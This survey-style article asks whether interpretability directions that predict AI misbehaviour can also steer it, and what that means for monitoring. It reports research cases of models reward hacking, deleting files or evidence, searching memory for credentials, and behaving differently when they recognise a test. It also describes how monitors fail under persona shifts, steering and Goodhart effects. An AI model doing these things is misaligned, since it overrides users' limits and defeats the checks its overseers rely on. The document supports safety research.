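In artificial data where they knew the true direction of the feature, the ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference matched it (a rank correlation of 0.91). A low ratio may therefore mean that the examples have produced a poor estimate of the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes one way this happens. If the differences between paired examples point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. Two differences of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length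 0.71, and two in opposite directions average to zero. Agreement between the individual differences and their average was also a good predictor in Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiments, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

Part of the correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio may come from the length of the mean difference. A longer mean difference raises the ratio and, unless the researchers rescale the vector before using it, also gives a bigger push at the same nominal strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test free text either, so a high ratio might predict a change in the scores of two answers but not in what the model writes. Bas and Novak did test free text, which could be another reason the two studies disagree.

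### Forecasts for single attempts and for side effects

A forecast for a whole dataset can't identify which prompts steering will fail on. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) therefore tries to predict from the model's internal state whether a steering attempt will succeed, before the model finishes its answer. One motivation is that the same steering strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

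*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the same idea to the side effects of steering. One of its measures divides the overall change in the model's next-token probabilities by the size of the steering effect, so a feature scores badly if steering it changes those probabilities a lot but has little of the steering effect. Another measures how much the size of the steering effect varies between texts.

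Shafran and Geva's causal probes include a forecast in the choice of direction, because they are restricted to directions that affect the output. The logit lens takes about 10% more computation than running the model normally, and Billa estimates that it takes about one-thirtieth of the computation needed to try every layer of a 32-layer model. Researchers can therefore use it to decide which layers and concepts to test first, but it can't show how pushing the model along a direction will affect honesty over a whole conversation.

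## What does the gap mean for attempts to align models by steering them?

Aligning a model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend. A direction that predicts cheating, deception or some other unwanted behaviour could help in three ways. Developers can watch the probe score for signs of the behaviour, push activations along the direction to change the behaviour while the model runs, or use the direction to shape the model's training. Each use needs different evidence:

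| Use | Evidence needed | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The score predicts the behaviour under new conditions | The monitor misses the behaviour or raises too many false alarms |
| Steering | Pushing changes the behaviour in the contexts that matter, with tolerable side effects | The behaviour continues, or other abilities suffer |
| Shaping training | The score and the behaviour stay linked as training changes the model | The score improves but the behaviour does not |

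### Monitoring without control

A monitor can use a direction that predicts the behaviour without influencing it. The best signal to monitor may even be a trace of a decision the model has already made, provided it appears early enough for somebody to stop the action.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the others. It flags 90 bad runs and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged run in twelve is bad, but reviewers can find 90 of the 100 bad runs by reading 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000. Steering would alter all 100,000 runs. If steering worsened the answers in 1% of the harmless runs, 999 users would be affected, whereas the monitor's false alarms only take up reviewers' time.

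Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes monitors of this kind in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time. These probes would be useful even if pushing activations against the signal had no effect on the model's behaviour.

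Monitors can use written descriptions of activations instead of linear probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

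The main threat to a monitor is a change in conditions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, reports a test of one such change, in which directions for traits such as assertiveness were extracted again after a prompt had given the model a different persona. The directions changed with the persona, and these changes corresponded to differences in how well probes and steering worked. A monitor built on the default assistant may therefore work worse when a user has persuaded the model to adopt another persona, which is often when an operator most needs the monitor.

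### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced in 2025, are probably the strongest case for using one direction for several purposes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure then produces two groups of activations, one associated with the trait and one not, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means.

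Developers can use the vector to monitor and control the trait without retraining the model. Chen and co-workers also used the vectors during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits. The textbook also suggests using them to correct a trait after fine-tuning has changed it.

There are reasons to expect persona vectors to steer better than most predictive directions. They are mean differences, which usually steer better than probe weights. They also contrast the same model when it displays a trait and when it doesn't, which makes them more like the response contrasts that worked in earlier experiments than like contrasts between kinds of question.

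Steering with them can still make text less coherent. Bas and Novak used similar methods, and their steered text was much less coherent than prompted text. Very strong steering probably accounts for some of that loss, but a developer who wants to suppress a trait completely may need strong steering too.

The early evidence also concerned only a few traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in open models, partly because prompting alone does not reveal which behaviours a model suppresses or resists. The textbook describes another extension to the "Big Five" dimensions of personality, with one vector for each end of each dimension. Researchers could add these vectors together to control several traits at once.

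### Destructive actions by a coding agent

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports a case where persona vectors both predicted and controlled a behaviour in a large commercial model.

The behaviour was destructive action by a coding agent, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Anthropic's researchers took real transcripts of such actions, cut each one off just before the action, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there. They then steered the model with a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features. Three groups had reliable effects:

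| Direction | Level before destructive actions, compared with harmless ones | Effect of adding it on deliberation | Effect of adding it on destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" | Higher | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "paranoia" | Lower | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" | Lower | More | Fewer |

The levels in the second column come from runs without steering, so prediction and control agree in all three groups. The researchers did not expect calm to make destructive actions more likely. They suggest that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, which usually leads it to notice the risk.

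However, the researchers first selected directions that changed the behaviour and then checked whether the same directions predicted it. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how often directions chosen because they best predict a behaviour will also steer it.

The same card contains a warning for anyone who does search that way. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. An SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Subtracting the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. But adding it also reduced the credential search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the bad action more likely, while adding more suppressed it.

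Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both a forbidden action and its wrongness. Weak steering makes the model more likely to think of the action, while strong steering triggers a refusal. Consistent with this, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represented negative, intense emotions, although the similarity was small (a cosine of 0.13 for the closest three).

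If this is right, a developer who subtracts the feature everywhere may prevent some bad actions but remove what makes the model refuse others. Subtracting it worked on the transcript that Anthropic shows, but the researchers also found that such features inhibited bad actions in some contexts.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. If researchers could switch off this recognition, they could check whether the good behaviour remains. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports an attempt to switch it off by subtracting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and mean differences related to testing.

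The researchers used several sets of scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence against itself. The steered figures are the highest rates that any of the vectors produced:

| Scenarios | Model mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered | Misbehaved, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
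| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Every vector made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but most either raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or didn't raise it. Ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misbehaviour, so steering with a vector of that length doesn't generally make the model misbehave. But the random features also had less effect on how often the model mentioned tests, and vectors of equal length may not disrupt a model equally.

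Anthropic's researchers say they tuned the steering strength "ad hoc", looking for the largest effect that did not garble the text, and they call the effect on misbehaviour "highly dataset-dependent". In one honeypot, steering led the model to delete incriminating files without any written reasoning about whether it should. The model may normally behave well partly because it suspects a test, or the steering may only have damaged its reasoning.

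The features that influenced misbehaviour in these experiments were poor predictors of it. The researchers used four of them to try to predict which of 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This may be because nearly all honeypots look like tests, so the model's awareness of being tested varies too little between them to explain the differences in its behaviour. The switch in the coin machine was an extreme case, because it controlled the machine's behaviour but never varied in the records.

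Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three mean differences and better controls. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The researchers set the steering strength at about a tenth of the activation's typical length, roughly the most they could use before the model's output became strange. Suppressing awareness led to moderately more misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, but had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

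These experiments give some idea of how much a safety test's results depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. They can't give an upper limit, because the steering vector may remove only part of that awareness, in which case the experiment would underestimate its effect.

Later cards rely more on readings. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness that seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives 43% of audit transcripts a high score for this awareness, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. A high score is supposed to mean that the model's internal state connects the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on behaviour.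 This is the usual problem of inferring control from prediction. To learn whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness, researchers have to change the awareness or make the test harder to recognise.

### Training can change what a direction does

A direction that has passed every test can fail after more training. Anthropic's researchers tried to explain how Mythos Preview's misbehaviour had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found that the same feature often had a different effect on behaviour by the end of that stage, which made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active.

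For example, suppose a feature's average activity rises from 2 to 3 during post-training, while the effect of each unit of activity on the behaviour falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The feature's contribution to the behaviour then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, although it is 50% more active. Training can cause this by changing the later layers that use the feature, without changing the feature's direction.

Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how strongly SAE features affected behaviour and how much their activity changed during post-training. The researchers sometimes got better results from a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. In some cases, they found data that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

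The same problem appeared in the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing evaluation awareness had a greater effect on an earlier version of the model than on the final one, and with some vectors the earlier version misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who assumed that the effect measured on the earlier version still held would have been wrong about the released model.

Developers therefore need to repeat the tests from the last section, including those for side effects, after each round of training. They also need to retest any monitor, but to check that the behaviour still occurs with the same reading. If it does, the monitor can still work even when the layers after it have changed.

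### An attempt to subtract cheating

In 2026 an independent researcher compared several ways of steering Gemma 2-2B away from cheating. In each scenario, the model was a coding assistant that had failed a task seven times and would face shutdown if it failed again. It could keep trying honestly or cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified.

A combined vector for calm and confidence changed the rate of cheating a great deal, but not in the same way in every scenario. Each figure comes from 50 runs:

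| Way to cheat | Pushed away from calm and confidence | Not steered | Pushed towards calm and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a false "verified" variable | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a saved answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |

In the first row, steering appears to increase cheating in one direction and reduce it in the other, which resembles Anthropic's finding that calm makes destructive actions more likely. In the second row, steering in either direction nearly eliminated cheating.

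Another vector worked more consistently. It was the mean difference between stories about AI agents acting with authorisation and stories about agents acting without it. With 100 runs at each strength, reversing the direction of steering changed the rate of cheating by 14 to 52 percentage points in seven of nine conditions.

The researcher also trained probes on activations from the model's responses. These probes separated cheating from honest responses well within a condition, but subtracting their directions did not consistently reduce cheating. In five of six tests, the cheating rate changed by no more than 10 points. In the sixth, it fell by 30 points based on ratings from one of the two language models used to judge the responses, but the other model's ratings did not confirm the drop.

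Each of these tests used only 30 to 50 runs, so it could easily have missed a real change of 20 points. The two judges agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment can rule out a large and consistent effect of the probe directions in this one small model, but not a moderate effect in a particular scenario.

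The evidence doesn't establish the researcher's conclusion that adding directions works and suppressing them does not, because the researcher didn't suppress the emotion direction the way they suppressed the probe directions. The difference in results could come from the type of intervention or from the directions themselves. A probe trained on finished responses may well have found a trace left by cheating rather than a cause of it, which would explain why removing it had so little effect.

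Other probes, which read the activations before the model began to respond, would also have made poor monitors. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the training and test runs came from the same condition, but close to 0.5 on a condition left out of training. Much of what they had learned apparently applied only to the conditions in their training data.

### When a predictor becomes a target

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018. In one, causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the measure does not achieve the goal. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller.

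The two coin machines show what happens to the measure. In both, the signal S and the behaviour B agree 82% of the time, but in one a hidden coin causes both, and in the other B copies S. Suppose somebody who wants less of the behaviour now sets S to 0 in 80% of the runs where it would have been 1:

| | Either machine, before | Hidden coin, after | B copies S, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with S = 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
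| Runs with the behaviour | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Chance of the behaviour when S = 0 | 18% | 46% | 18% |

In the machine with the hidden coin, the signal improves greatly, but the behaviour is as common as before. The signal also loses most of its value as a warning, because the chance of the behaviour at a reading of 0 rises from 18% to 46%. In the other machine, the behaviour becomes rarer, and the chance of it at a reading of 0 stays the same.

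Training a model against a probe can lower the probe's score without making the behaviour less common, which leaves the probe less reliable. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, and developers need to measure the behaviour separately.

Steering can also be subject to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal version of Goodhart's law, in which a relation that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A probe score that predicts honesty between 2 and 5 may be unrelated to honesty at 20, and strong steering can easily push the score that high.

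Steering can also interfere with monitoring in a simpler way when both use the same direction. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 3, and a developer steers the model by subtracting 2 from the score at the same layer. A run that would have scored 4.6 now scores 2.6 and raises no alarm, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The developer can avoid this by measuring the score before subtracting or by lowering the alarm threshold to 1. But if steering also changes how the score relates to the behaviour, the developer needs to recalibrate the monitor on steered runs.

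### Reasons to steer anyway

Steering can still be useful despite this gap. It works well for refusal, and a developer who finds that a vector reliably reduces a bad behaviour on new prompts can use it without knowing why it works. The developer does need to check whether the behaviour changes enough without unacceptable side effects, and whether a simpler method would work better. In AxBench, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested.

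Steering is also quick to apply and easy to undo. A developer can turn it off for one user or one task, which is much harder with a change to the model's weights. Developers can also search directly for directions that change behaviour, rather than assume that a direction that predicts it will do so. In 2024, Anthropic steered a model with features related to social bias and found that the text on which a feature was active did not always indicate its effects. For example, features that seemed to concern gender bias could also change age bias. But one "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without much damage to the abilities the researchers tested.

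*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the same neurons for detection and steering. A neuron in a feed-forward block becomes active on certain inputs and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its activity can serve as a detector and its vector can be used to steer. In open models, the selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered about as well as trained methods. A single neuron can do both jobs partly because the weights that determine when it is active are separate from the vector it adds.

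For now, steering may be most valuable as an experimental tool. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names the evaluation-awareness experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of useful interpretability work. The experiments didn't produce a safer model, but they helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its own safety tests, and even an imperfect vector can help with that. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Under that approach, researchers judge a steering method by its measured results rather than by their interpretation of the direction.

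The greater danger is that developers will believe they have control when they do not. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A vector that suppresses deception in every test but not in unusual situations could be worse than no vector if a developer drops other precautions because of it.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

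Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Its plan centres on monitoring for misbehaviour that the model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

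One reason to read a model's activations is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

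A monitor for unspoken misbehaviour can rely on prediction alone, as long as the prediction holds up in new situations and after further training. But an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real computer system during a test needs causal evidence. A feature that was active during the attack might have caused it, resulted from it or nearly prevented it, and the investigator would have to intervene on the feature to find out which.
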